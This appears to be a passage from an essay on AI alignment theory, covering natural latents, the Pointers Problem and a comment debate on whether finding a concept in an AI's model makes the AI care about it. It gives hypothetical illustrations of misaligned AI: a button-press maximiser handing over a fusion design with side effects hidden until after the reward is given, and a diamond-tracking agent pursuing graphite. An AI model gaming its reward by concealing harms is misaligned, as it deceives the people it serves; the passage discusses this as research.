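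Exact natural latents are rare, since they require some function of X₁ to equal some function of X₂ in every case. Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow small errors, measured by how uncertain Alice's latent remains, on average, once we know Bob's. Like the logit-distance guarantee, this measure is an average, so it allows large errors in rare situations. Their theorem also assumes that both agents divide their observations into the same parts and make the same predictions about them. Agents with different beliefs may not meet the second assumption. For example, someone who believes in ghosts may well expect different noises at night than someone who doesn't.

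### Finding a variable and caring about it

In the discussion under *The Pointers Problem*, one commenter argues that people will be able to find the right variable in an advanced AI's model by describing the concept in English. Getting the AI to care about the concept would remain a separate "motivation problem". The commenter imagines an alien who, after a long conversation, understands human happiness perfectly but still doesn't care about it, which is a different failure from a child's belief in ghosts.

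Wentworth replies that a matching variable somewhere in the AI is not enough. The designers have to know which variable it is, or be able to refer to it some other way, before they can build a training signal around it. His example is an AI that learns to maximise how often a person presses a button. The person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still deliver a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

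Another commenter separates two meanings of understanding. An AI might know which things in the world a person's words refer to, or it might only predict how the person will behave when someone uses those words, and doing the second well doesn't guarantee the first. A third commenter thinks language models have largely solved the problem in practice, since a robot controlled by one can pass the butter when asked, without any mathematical account of what "butter" refers to.

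The butter example works because the person can see whether the butter arrived. For diamond, the English word has the same weakness as a pointer built from output tokens, because a model that learned the word from people fooled by moissanite will also call moissanite "diamond".

The first commenter is right that finding a variable and making an agent pursue it are separate tasks. Wentworth also treats writing a specification and getting an AI to follow it as separate problems. Identifiability theory helps only with finding the variable. An agent could have a coordinate that tracked diamond exactly, report its value without error, and still spend its whole budget on graphite.
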